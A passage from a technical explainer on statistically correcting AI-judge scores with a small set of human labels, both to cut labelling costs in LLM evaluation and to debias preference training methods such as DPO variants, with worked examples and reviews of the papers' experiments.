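| 0.50 | 10.0 | 40% | 47% | 6-fold |

A large reasoning model may be too expensive for this purpose. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for judging the relevance of search results, compares the costs of three judges. A judge built on OpenAI's o3 costs 92 times as much as a small eight-billion-parameter judge, and a human costs at least 154 times as much. If the human cost is close to 154, a human label is only 1.7 times as expensive as one from the o3 judge, and the correction would lose money unless ρ² exceeded about 0.94. With the small judge, a ρ² of one third would save about 26%, although the formula leaves out the fixed cost of training that judge to imitate the large one.

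### Measured savings

In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette measured ρ² for current evaluation data. They used 33,000 human votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers, and about 3,360 votes on six models from MT-Bench. For every pair of models with at least 100 votes, they calculated the squared correlation between the votes and the judge's scores, counting a tie as half a win. They then averaged over the pairs, 121 on Chatbot Arena and 14 on MT-Bench.

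The judges were GPT-4 and three much smaller reward models. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two rewards into a probability. They fine-tuned two of the reward models on human votes. To keep the test fair, they trained a separate copy for each language model without the comparisons involving that model, then measured the correlation on those comparisons.

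| Judge | Average saving, Chatbot Arena | Average saving, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

An off-the-shelf judge saved at most about one label in eight (12.2%), and fine-tuning raised that to about one in four (24.8%) on Chatbot Arena. Fine-tuning helped less on MT-Bench, probably because it had only a tenth as many votes to train on. These figures assume that AI scores are nearly free. If a human label costs 100 times as much as an AI score, the cost formula reduces the savings to about 5% without fine-tuning and 16% with it.

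The fine-tuned figure also doesn't count the human votes used for training, which already existed. On Chatbot Arena, each copy of the judge was trained on up to about 30,000 votes. Fine-tuning Skywork saved an extra 16.5 labels per hundred, so a developer who had to buy 30,000 votes would make up for them only after evaluations that would otherwise need about 180,000 labels. Fine-tuning makes sense for a developer who has old preference data and many new models to test.

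Zhou and colleagues say it is an advantage that the saving is predictable, since a developer can estimate ρ² from a small pilot before paying for the full evaluation. That estimate is rough, though. If a pilot with 100 labels gives a correlation of 0.35, the estimated saving is 12%, but the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.51, so the true saving could be from 3% to 26%.

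Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) report somewhat larger savings on similar data in *AutoEval Done Right*. They took 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 20 models and hid all but a few of the human votes. They had GPT-4o mini judge every comparison, then used PPI++ to estimate each model's Bradley–Terry coefficient, which measures its strength on a common scale. The effective sample size rose by 20% to 25%, which saves 17% to 20% of the labels. With other judges the gain ranged from 20% to 35%, a saving of up to 26%. The two papers differ in their judges and in the quantity they estimate, so it isn't clear why *AutoEval* saved more labels.

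The same method did even better outside language. Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the automated score. This raised the effective sample size by about 50%, saving about one third of the human labels. They found a similar gain when ranking models that predict the effects of protein mutations, where a separate model supplied the automated predictions. Even a mediocre predictor increased the effective sample size by 10% in the protein test.

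Stronger language models have not obviously raised these numbers. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 39,716 non-tied Chatbot Arena comparisons and agreed with the human vote on 68.3% of them. If the first and second responses won about equally often, as they should when the site shows them in random order, that agreement corresponds to a ρ² of about 13%. This is close to GPT-4's 12.2%, although the datasets and the treatment of ties differ. For a particular pair of models, ρ² could be lower, because part of the overall agreement comes from users and the judge both recognising the stronger model.

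The low figure may be due more to the votes than to the judge. Chatbot Arena users ask their own questions, apply their own standards and vote once, so a large part of the variance is probably disagreement that no judge could predict. Testing this would require several independent votes on the same pair of answers, which the site's ordinary data don't provide.

In a small evaluation, a saving of this size is only a handful of labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses 493 human votes between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and treats a random 10% as the labelled set to imitate a developer with little human data. That gives 49 labelled comparisons and 444 treated as unlabelled. With a ρ² of 0.13, the correction would make an estimate from those 49 labels as precise as an uncorrected estimate from about 56.

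Small reward models can also save calls to a more expensive AI judge. Zhou and colleagues repeated their measurements with GPT-4 in place of the humans. The two-billion-parameter GRM saved 22.8% of the GPT-4 judgements on Chatbot Arena, about twice the share of human votes it saved. The result would be an unbiased estimate of GPT-4's judgements, including their biases, so this method reduces the cost of AI evaluation but doesn't replace any human labels.

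### When the judge is weaker than the model

A developer testing a new frontier model often has no judge that is better than the model itself. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the savings in this case. Each of the model's answers has a true score of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the judge assigns its own 0 or 1. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half. The correction can therefore save at most half the human labels, however many answers the judge scores.

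Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of its answers and a judge agrees with the true scores 95% of the time. A rule that passed every answer would be just as accurate but would find no failures. At best, out of every 100 answers, the judge flags all five failures and wrongly flags five successes, which gives a ρ² of 0.47. If it catches only half the failures and wrongly flags the same number of successes, ρ² falls to 0.22. If the judge's agreement rate stays equal to the model's success rate, the best-case ρ² approaches one half as both rates approach 100%.

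The limit is much lower if the model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others. If each question has only two possible answers, the judge then marks every failure as a success, because both give the same wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 1/9 in this case, so the judge can save at most 11% of the human labels. This extreme case is relevant in practice because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

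A cleverer formula would not get around the limit. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance than the control variate. For 0/1 scores, Dorner and colleagues later proved the stronger result that no unbiased estimator ever has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. Their proof assumes that the developer draws the labelled items at random and that the estimator uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts and answers. When the judge gives probabilities, they prove the factor-of-two limit only for PPI, using a version of the agreement condition for recalibrated scores.

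Their measurements mostly stayed below the limit even where its conditions didn't hold. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they replaced the answer key with a judge's answers and calculated the largest possible saving for each combination of judge and model. With 0/1 scores, the saving was often far below half, and exceeded half only when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The savings increased when they used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the answers, slightly exceeding half for Llama 3 70B but staying below half for the stronger Claude 3.5.

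On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, some of the savings Dorner and colleagues found were close to half. Zhou and colleagues found 11.9% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, and differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Dorner and colleagues combined several experts' votes into a majority verdict, which removes some of the human disagreement, and they dropped ties. They also pooled each model's comparisons against all its opponents, so the judge's agreement with humans about which opponents were weak counted toward the savings. Zhou and colleagues took one pair of models at a time and kept the ties. Their figure is the better guide for a developer who wants to compare two particular models and pays for each vote.

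Whether the theorem applies to preference comparisons depends on how close the contest is. It requires the model's "success rate", here its win rate, to be at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with humans. In the running example the model wins 60% of its comparisons and the judge agrees with humans on 80%, so the condition fails. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the correction multiplies the effective sample size by at most 2/ε. If the model's losses count as mistakes, its error rate is 40% and the judge's is 20%, so ε is one half and the limit is a factor of four, or a saving of 75%. The judge's actual ρ² allows a saving of only 33%. In close comparisons, the weak correlation between human and AI scores therefore limits the saving more tightly than the theorem does.

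Dorner and colleagues name several ways to save more than half of the human labels. Judging may be much easier than the task itself, as when a program can check an answer that was hard to find. Developers may also have enough data to train a specialised judge. On Chatbot Arena, for example, fine-tuned reward models saved a quarter of the labels, which was twice GPT-4's saving but still less than half.

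Developers could also save more labels by dividing the items into groups and applying the correction within each, since a judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger on some topics. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the saving stayed below half in every subject. The saving exceeded half in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

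More recent methods drop the theorem's other assumptions. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to predict, from the comparison itself, whether GPT-5.2 will agree with the human vote. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to evaluations that choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes. Both approaches use human effort or AI scores where they are most informative, which the simple correction with one weight and random labelling can't do.

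## How is the correction built into preference training?

A win rate is a single number, but training needs more than that. Fitting a reward model, or a policy with DPO, means searching for the parameter setting with the lowest average loss, so developers need an estimate of that loss at every setting the search might visit. At any one setting the average loss is again a single number, and the same correction applies:

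corrected loss = human loss(n) + λ·[AI loss(N) − AI loss(n)]

Human loss(n) is the average logistic loss on the n labelled pairs, with the human label Y as the target. AI loss(n) is the same average with the AI score F as the target, and AI loss(N) is the AI-score version on the N additional pairs. If the labelled pairs are drawn at random from the pool, the difference between the two AI losses has an expected value of zero at any fixed parameter setting, so the corrected loss is unbiased there.

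### The correction acts only on disagreements

In the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(m)) − y·m, the label y appears only in the second term, so subtracting the AI loss on a pair from the human loss cancels the first:

human loss − AI loss = (F − Y)·m

At full weight (λ = 1), the corrected loss is therefore

AI loss(N) + average of (F − Y)·m over the n labelled pairs

The model trains on AI labels, with a correction term added for pairs that a human has also labelled. When the correction's weight λ is 1, the term is zero if the human and the AI judge agree. If the judge picks the first response and the human picks the second, the term is +m, where m is the margin by which the model favours the first response, so minimising the term lowers the margin. In the opposite case the term is −m, and minimising it raises the margin. When λ is below 1, each human-labelled pair on which the two agree also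 contributes 1 − λ times its ordinary loss.

In the earlier example, humans split evenly between a long and a short response, while the judge picks the long one 60% of the time. If the model gives all these pairs the same margin m in favour of the long response, the AI loss averages log(1 + exp(m)) − 0.6m, which is lowest at a margin of about 0.4. On the labelled pairs F − Y averages 0.1, so the correction adds 0.1m. The total is log(1 + exp(m)) − 0.5m, which is lowest at zero, the margin that matches the even human split. With 500 labelled pairs and 80% agreement between the judge and humans, sampling noise would typically move the fitted margin about 0.08 away from zero, compared with 0.09 for human labels alone.

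An ordinary label stops influencing the model once the margin strongly favours the labelled response, but the correction term has a slope of +1 or −1 at every margin, so it keeps influencing the model. Later in training, a flexible model may therefore push the margins of these few pairs to extremes.

### Several judges at different prices

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model with Both Human and Artificial Intelligence Feedback Data*, built a corrected DPO loss for several AI judges at once. They rank the judges by how closely each resembles human raters, and assume that the better ones cost more. Humans label n pairs. The best judge scores M₁ pairs, which include those n, and the next judge scores M₂ pairs, which include the M₁. With two judges the loss is

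human loss(n) + λ₁·[judge 1 loss(M₁) − judge 1 loss(n)] + λ₂·[judge 2 loss(M₂) − judge 2 loss(M₁)]

The first bracket corrects for an unrepresentative draw of human-labelled pairs, but the best judge's average over M₁ pairs is itself uncertain. The second bracket uses the cheaper judge to reduce that uncertainty, and further judges extend the chain in the same way. Both brackets average zero. Because the sets overlap, the best weight for each judge is the covariance of its loss with the human loss, divided by the variance of its own loss, whatever the sizes of the sets. At those weights the variance is

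Var(human loss)·[(1 − ρ₁²)/n + (ρ₁² − ρ₂²)/M₁ + ρ₂²/M₂]

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of the two judges' losses with the human loss.

Adding more judges saves little. If ρ₁² is one third and a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's score, one judge cuts the total cost by 24%. Adding a second judge with ρ₂² of 0.25, at a tenth of the first one's price, raises the saving to 26%. The best plan then buys about 3.5 scores from the better judge and 19 from the cheaper one for each human label. The saving can't exceed 33% however cheap the extra judges are, because the best judge determines how low the variance can go. If one judge is free, Zhang and colleagues advise developers to run it on a very large set and drop every judge ranked below it.

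To choose the weights and set sizes, the developer starts with a warm-up. Humans and every judge label the same small random set of pairs, and the developer trains the model on the human labels. The developer then computes all the losses under this partly trained model, estimates their variances and covariances, and solves numerically for the set sizes that minimise the variance within the budget. Because the model has just fitted the human labels on these pairs, the losses on those labels will be smaller than they would be on new pairs. Estimating the covariances on pairs held out of the warm-up training would avoid this problem.

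Zhang and colleagues state that the corrected loss has a lower variance than the human-only loss at every parameter setting. They assume that the human and AI losses have a positive covariance everywhere, but that isn't enough. With one judge, the correction changes the variance by

(1/n − 1/M₁)·[λ²·Var(AI loss) − 2λ·Cov(human loss, AI loss)]

The correction reduces variance only if λ is below 2·Cov/Var(AI loss). The covariance and variance both depend on the margins, which change during training, while λ stays at its warm-up value.

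The limit can move a long way, as an invented example shows. Half the pairs answer factual questions and half tell jokes, and humans and the judge each choose the first response half the time. They agree on 90% of the factual pairs, but on jokes the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the humans'. When the model gives factual pairs a margin of 2 and jokes a margin of zero, the best weight is 0.82. When the margins are swapped, the best weight is 0.09 and any weight above 0.17 adds noise. Keeping the weight at 0.82 would then give the loss 53% more variance than using human labels alone, even though the covariance is positive in both cases.

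The claim also fails at the start of DPO. The policy is then identical to the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every loss is log 2, whatever the label. The loss has no variance for the correction to reduce, even though different labels already give different gradients. The noise in the gradient is what matters for the next training step.

Zhang and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a small open language model, on 1,000 human-labelled pairs. GPT-4 scored 1,500 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2,000 and Llama 2 scored 2,500. The team fixed these sizes in advance, so the experiment doesn't test the budget calculation. GPT-4 scored only 500 pairs beyond the human-labelled ones. With that many, even a perfect judge would have reduced the variance of the loss by just a third, and a judge with a ρ² of one third would have reduced it by 11%.

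The researchers then measured how often the trained model's answers to 80 yes/no questions matched the human answers, and averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 only | 27.9 | 2.0 |
| Human only | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| Human, corrected with one judge | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| Human, corrected with three judges | 31.9 | 2.9 |

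The scores rank in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are too small to tell the methods apart. Using three judges gains 2.6 points over human labels alone, with a standard error of about 1.7. Using one judge gains 1.4 points, which is little more than one question (1.25 points) if the scores are percentages. All five scores are below chance for yes/no questions, so the test may mostly measure whether such a small model answers in the required format.

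### When the human labels come from other responses

Developers often have human labels for responses that a different model wrote, such as those in a public dataset. The judge may make different mistakes on those responses, and the measured error then doesn't carry over. Xia and colleagues address this in debiased DPO (DDPO), the correction behind their improvement over pooled labels. DDPO uses full weight and multiplies each pair's correction by a density ratio w:

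AI loss(N) + average of w·(F − Y)·m over the n labelled pairs

The weight w is the product of two ratios, one for each response in the pair. Each ratio is the response's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. Pairs that are common in the AI-labelled set but rare in the human-labelled set therefore count for more.

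Suppose half the AI-labelled pairs compare a long response with a short one, but only a fifth of the human-labelled pairs do. The judge picks the long response ten percentage points too often in these pairs and is unbiased on the rest. Its average error is five points on the AI-labelled set but only two on the human-labelled set. Weighting the human-labelled long–short pairs by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the other human-labelled pairs by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 raises the human-labelled estimate to five points. The uneven weights reduce precision, so 500 weighted pairs give an estimate about as precise as 320 unweighted ones would.

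For real responses, the weights can be far more uneven, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If one model gives every token a probability 1% higher than the other, w for two responses of 200 tokens each is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54. The theory behind DDPO assumes that the ratios stay within limits. The weights also adjust only for differences between responses, so the prompts in the two sets must come from the same distribution.

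Xia and colleagues prove a bound on DDPO's regret, the gap in expected reward between the best policy and the trained one. The bound has three parts. The first shrinks as AI labels accumulate. The second comes from the human labels, shrinks as n grows, and is proportional to the square root of the rate at which human and judge disagree. The third comes from errors in the density ratios and also shrinks when disagreement is rare. The whole bound grows as β, the strength of the penalty on drift, gets smaller.

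In the running example, with many AI scores, using full weight replaces the human label's variance of 0.24 with the variance of the disagreement, 0.194, so each human label is worth about 1.24 ordinary ones. A literal reading of the bound would give five for a judge with 20% disagreement, because the bound leaves out constant factors.

### What the DDPO experiments show

Xia and colleagues also tested DDPO on summaries of forum posts and on dialogue, where the true labels came from people. They again flipped 40% of the labels and trusted a fifth of the pairs. The table gives win rates in per cent, against the starting model for film reviews and against reference responses for the other two tasks. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, and GPT-4o mini judged the summaries and dialogue.

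| Task (sampling temperature) | Starting model | Pooled labels | DDPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries (0.1) | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Summaries (1.0) | 30.2 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Dialogue (0.1) | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue (0.7) | 49.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |

DDPO clearly beats pooling everywhere, but the flipped labels can hardly have helped it. They agree with the true labels only 60% of the time, and giving them full weight starts to reduce noise only at about 75% agreement. If preferences are evenly split and there are four further pairs for each trusted one, estimating a share with full weight gives 1.85 times the variance of using the trusted labels alone. Even the best weight, 0.16, would reduce the variance by only 3%.

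By that reasoning, a model trained only on the trusted fifth of the labels could well have matched or beaten DDPO, but the main results don't include one. DDPO came within three points of training on all the true labels, and scored slightly higher in two rows. This may mean only that a fifth of the labels was nearly enough for these tasks.

The trusted pairs were a random sample from the same pool, so the correct density ratio was 1 for every pair. These experiments therefore did not test the reweighting.

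### Correcting a preference probability

DDPO inherits the Bradley–Terry assumption from DPO. Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), does not make this assumption. DIPO builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues published in 2024. IPO trains the policy to maximise the probability that a human would prefer its response to one from the reference policy, minus the usual penalty for drifting from that policy.

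At each DIPO training step, the policy writes one response to each prompt and the reference policy writes two. The judge estimates the probability that a human would prefer the policy's response to each reference response, and the average is a first, biased estimate of the objective. DIPO subtracts the judge's error, F − Y, measured on the human-labelled pairs. It weights those pairs by density ratios so that they resemble comparisons between the current policy and the reference policy. The ratios must be recomputed as the policy changes, and they become more uneven the further it moves from the model that wrote the labelled responses. Xia and colleagues clip them to a fixed range for stability. Clipping causes no bias as long as the true ratios stay inside the range, which their proofs assume.

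DIPO's regret bound concerns the probability of beating the reference policy. The bound increases with β and decreases as either kind of label accumulates. Its last term is the judge's error multiplied by the error in the estimated response probabilities. This term is zero if the developer knows the model that wrote the responses, however biased the judge is.

Even with unlimited AI labels, the bound shrinks only as fast as human labels accumulate, so it doesn't show that the judge helps. A separate result shows that DIPO's estimate of the preference probability eventually has a smaller mean squared error than a human-only estimate, and that it reaches the efficiency bound when there are far more AI labels than human ones. But the proof requires the judge's preference probabilities to converge to the human ones, and a judge with a lasting bias toward long answers doesn't meet this condition.

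On film reviews, with the same 40% flips, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons with the starting model. IPO won 79.9% when trained on pooled labels and 96.4% when trained on all true labels. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a human-only estimate of the objective to the corrected one, won 89.6%. If both estimates handle the human labels in the same way, their sum is twice a corrected estimate with λ = 1/2. DIPO+ beat DIPO in all seven comparisons that Xia and colleagues report, which fits the calculation that full weight was too high for such poor labels. But doubling the objective also halves the relative strength of the drift penalty, which may explain some of the gain.

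A last test on summaries replaced the flipped labels with labels from a real judge, Qwen3-30B, and used gpt-oss-20b in place of the humans. The two models agreed on 78% of pairs. DIPO's advantage over pooling shrank to 1.4 points at the lower temperature (79.0% against 77.6%) and 2.3 points at the higher (67.8% against 65.5%), as expected when the AI labels are better. In the corresponding DDPO test, Qwen3-30B supplied the "human" labels. Because models stood in for humans in both tests, the results show that the correction can move a model towards whichever source the developer treats as the reference, but not whether it fixes the mistakes AI judges make about human preferences.

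### Folding the correction into the labels

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the correction to diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. The judge scores all N + n pairs, and its average over them enters at full weight. With overlapping sets, this is the doubly robust estimate. Since the logistic loss is linear in the label, all the terms for a pair can be merged into one ordinary loss with an altered target:

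- F for a pair with only an AI score
- F + [(N + n)/n]·(Y − F) for a pair with a human label

When the judge agrees with the human label, the second target equals that label. When it disagrees, the target moves past the human label by an amount that depends on how scarce human labels are. If humans have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. A pair the judge scores 1 and the human scores 0 gets a target of 1 − 4 = −3, and the reverse case gets a target of 4. No predicted probability can reach either value, so training on the pair always pushes its margin in the same direction, and only the other pairs limit how far it moves.

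When the AI labels are completely wrong, the loss proposed by Pham and colleagues matches the human-only loss on average but can have higher variance, although they say it reduces to the human-labelled data when samples are large. With evenly split preferences, an unlimited number of AI scores and a judge that always contradicts the human, giving the AI scores full weight produces four times the variance of human labels alone.

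Their experiments include the comparison that Xia and colleagues left out. They trained two image models, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. People labelled 1,250 of each 5,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, labelled the other 3,750. The scores below are PickScores, which come from an automatic metric trained on people's choices between images.

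| Dataset and model | 1,250 human labels | Pooled human and AI | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO beat the human-only model in all four settings and roughly matched the model trained on four times as many human labels. Its score had a standard deviation below 0.01 over 15 test runs with different random seeds, so random variation in the generated images doesn't explain the gains on FiFA-5K. On HPDv2 there was little room for improvement, since quadrupling the human labels added at most 0.05 to the score.

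These gains are larger than noise reduction alone should produce. Qwen agreed with the human labels on about 80% of pairs. At that rate, with three pairs labelled only by Qwen for each human-labelled pair, the correction should reduce the variance of an estimated share by about 15%. The 1,250 human labels would then be about as informative as 1,470 without the correction, not 5,000.

Two of Pham and colleagues' other tests suggest that something else contributed. In one, they replaced Qwen's labels with true labels after flipping 20% of them at random. These labels matched the true ones as often as Qwen's did, but DeDPO scored 21.72 on FiFA-5K with SD1.5, slightly below the human-only 21.76. In the other, they used labels from CLIP, an older image–text model that matched the human labels only about half the time. CLIP's labels should have added only noise, yet in the same setting DeDPO scored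 21.90 with them, almost as high as with Qwen's. In the other three settings, CLIP's labels gave no gain over human labels alone.

Repetition is one possible explanation. At 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, the human-only run would pass through its 1,250 pairs about a hundred times, while the DeDPO run would pass through 5,000 pairs about 26 times. The additional images may have limited overfitting regardless of their labels. An automatic metric did the scoring, which may also matter because its scores could be closer to Qwen's judgments than an individual rater's would be.

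The results with larger AI-labelled sets fit the theory better. Pham and colleagues used about 1,200 human labels on SD1.5 and raised the number of AI-labelled pairs from 3,800 to 98,800. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, as expected with a variance floor. Pooling's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,800 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,800, when there were about eighty AI labels for every human one.

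### What the judge can add to a good reward model

The last method uses no outside judge. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, call it variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO). They first train an auxiliary model on preference data to predict the probability that a human prefers one response to another. It can be larger than the reward model they ultimately want, or free of the Bradley–Terry assumption. For the further pairs, they sample new responses to the same prompts from the reference policy, the model that wrote the human-labelled responses. The loss is

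human loss(n) − auxiliary loss(n) + auxiliary loss(new responses)

This is the corrected loss at full weight, with the auxiliary model's probability as F. If the developer knows the reference policy, the last two terms cancel on average, no matter how poor the auxiliary model is. The correction removes noise from sampling responses from the reference policy. It can't remove noise from the choice of prompts, which stay the same, or from the choice of raters.

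Ye and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the correction reduces the variance of the trained parameters and the regret of the policy, but only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting reproduces human preferences exactly.

The same reason limits how much an outside AI judge can help with training. Suppose again that 90% of people prefer the first response in half the pairs and 30% do in the other half. When a developer estimates the overall win rate, an ideal judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 37.5%, because it accounts for the difference between the two kinds of pair, which a single average ignores. Now suppose the developer trains a reward model that can represent both kinds. With its best parameters, the model predicts 0.9 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. After subtracting the prediction, what remains of each human label depends only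 on which person rated the pair. A judge that sees only the prompt and the responses can't predict that remainder, so the remainder has zero covariance with the AI scores, and the best weight for estimating the parameters is λ = 0.

In large samples, AI labels can improve a preference-trained model without adding bias only if they carry information about preferences the model can't represent. Savings in human labels measured when estimating win rates don't carry over to training. Xia and colleagues' bound for DDPO assumes that the policy class can represent the true reward, and in that case the AI judge adds nothing once human labels are plentiful. Real reward models are surely misspecified to some degree. For example, Bradley–Terry rewards can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Developers may also have too few human labels for large-sample results to apply, and the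 theory doesn't establish how much a judge helps then.

Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, where earlier work suggests that noisy labels violate the Bradley–Terry model. A GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to standard DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature, and to those of Dr. DPO, the strongest of nine baselines, in 53% to 64%. VRPO used a hinge loss, which the researchers chose partly to prevent exploding gradients. DPO with the same hinge loss did worse than standard DPO, so the hinge loss alone doesn't explain the gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, whose prompts come from outside the training data, VRPO's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 93.0%, and Dr. DPO's was 92.2%.

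Lower variance may not have produced these gains. Ye and colleagues approximate the average over new responses by sampling one new pair per prompt. If they drew that pair once and reused it on every pass through the data, its noise would cancel the reduction in variance for a simple average, even with a perfectly calibrated auxiliary model. Drawing a new pair on each pass would avoid this.

VRPO also depends on knowing which model wrote the labelled responses. Ye and colleagues checked this on summaries of forum posts, using a public reference policy trained on different data from the test dataset. VRPO still won more than half its comparisons with DPO, but by a smaller margin than on dialogue. In a simulation with film reviews, the trained policy's reward was about 0.95 out of a possible 1 when both the reference policy and the auxiliary model were correct, 0.80 to 0.95 when only one was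 correct, and less than 0.80 when both were wrong.

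## How does it work in stochastic gradient steps?

Developers train a network in many small steps, each using a random batch of pairs. At each step they compute the batch's gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and move the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Because the batch is only a sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all pairs. The control variate now has to improve this estimate, even though the gradient over all pairs changes at every step as the parameters change.

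Suppose each batch holds n pairs with both a human label and an AI score, and N further pairs with an AI score alone. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, combine three averages:

corrected gradient = human gradient(n) + λ·[AI gradient(N) − AI gradient(n)]

For a preference pair with predicted probability p, each gradient is (p − label)·J, where J is the gradient of the margin. If p is 0.7 and the human prefers the first response while the AI judge prefers the second, then the human gradient is −0.3·J and the AI gradient is 0.7·J. Both gradients are always multiples of J, so they differ only in their coefficients.

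### The variance floor

For a gradient, variance means the expected squared distance from the average, added up over all parameters. Let σ² be the variance of the human gradient from one pair, σ_f² the variance of the AI gradient, and C their covariance. The algebra is the same as for a win rate:

variance = [σ² − 2λC + λ²σ_f²]/n + λ²σ_f²/N

The best weight is λ = [N/(N + n)]·C/σ_f². Substituting it gives the minimum that Frankel and colleagues report:

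S/n + C²/[(N + n)·σ_f²], where S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

Adding more AI scores shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change S/n, the variance floor. No choice of λ can bring the variance below this floor, although a biased estimate can. S equals (1 − ρ²)·σ², where ρ is now the correlation between human and AI gradients rather than between labels.

Frankel and colleagues point out that S is zero only if the two gradients, after subtracting their averages, are proportional on every pair. They call this a far stronger condition than agreement on labels. Perfect agreement meets it because identical labels give identical gradients, but S can be almost as large as σ² even when agreement is high.

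One reason is that J is longer for some pairs than for others. Suppose the model is untrained, so that p is one half everywhere, and that the average gradient is small. The judge guesses on 40% of pairs and matches the human on the rest, for 80% agreement overall. The correction can remove only 7% of the variance if J is twice as long on the pairs where the judge guesses, but 73% if J is twice as long on the other pairs.

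The correlation also changes as the model learns. In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer the first response in half the pairs, 30% prefer it in the other half, and the judge always picks the majority's choice. The reward model has one margin for each kind of pair, and both start at zero.

| | Start of training | Model matches human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 80% | 80% |
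| Variance of human gradient, σ² | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Variance of AI gradient, σ_f² | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Covariance, C | 0.075 | 0 |
| Best λ with many AI scores | 0.6 | 0 |
| Variance the correction can remove | 22.5% | 0% |

At the start, both gradients reflect the difference between the two kinds of pair, which the model hasn't learned yet. Once the model learns this difference, the gradients reflect only disagreement among raters, so the covariance between them is zero. Keeping λ at 0.6 would then give 6% more variance than using human labels alone.

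### Tuning the weight during training

PP-SSL adjusts λ at every step. The expected squared length of an unbiased gradient estimate is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance. Since λ doesn't affect the true gradient, making the corrected gradient shorter on average also makes it less noisy. Let d be the difference between the two AI gradients, AI gradient(N) − AI gradient(n). The slope of the squared length in λ is

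2 × (inner product of d and the corrected gradient)

PP-SSL lowers λ if d points the same way as the corrected gradient, because the correction is then lengthening that gradient, and raises λ if they point in opposite directions. It keeps λ between 0 and 1 and sets the size of each change with AdaGrad, a method that takes smaller steps as past slopes accumulate. The new λ applies only to the next batch. Like sample splitting, this keeps λ independent of the labels it multiplies, so the estimate stays unbiased as long as each batch is new.

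AdaGrad's first change to λ is about 0.71 before the limits apply, whatever the data, so λ can swing widely at first. Later changes shrink, and they shrink faster if the early gradients were large, so λ may be slow to follow a best value that keeps falling.

Shoham and colleagues prove that after T steps, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order √(V/T), plus terms that shrink as 1/T. A short gradient means that training has nearly levelled off, though not necessarily at the best possible model. With r = n/N, the variance term is

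V = (4σ²/n)·[σ_e²/(σ_e² + σ²) + r]/(1 + r)

where σ_e² bounds the variance of the human gradient minus the AI gradient. Halving V halves the number of steps needed for the same bound. Having to learn λ adds only one of the terms that shrink as 1/T, so in the long run PP-SSL matches the rate of the fixed λ that minimises the bound.

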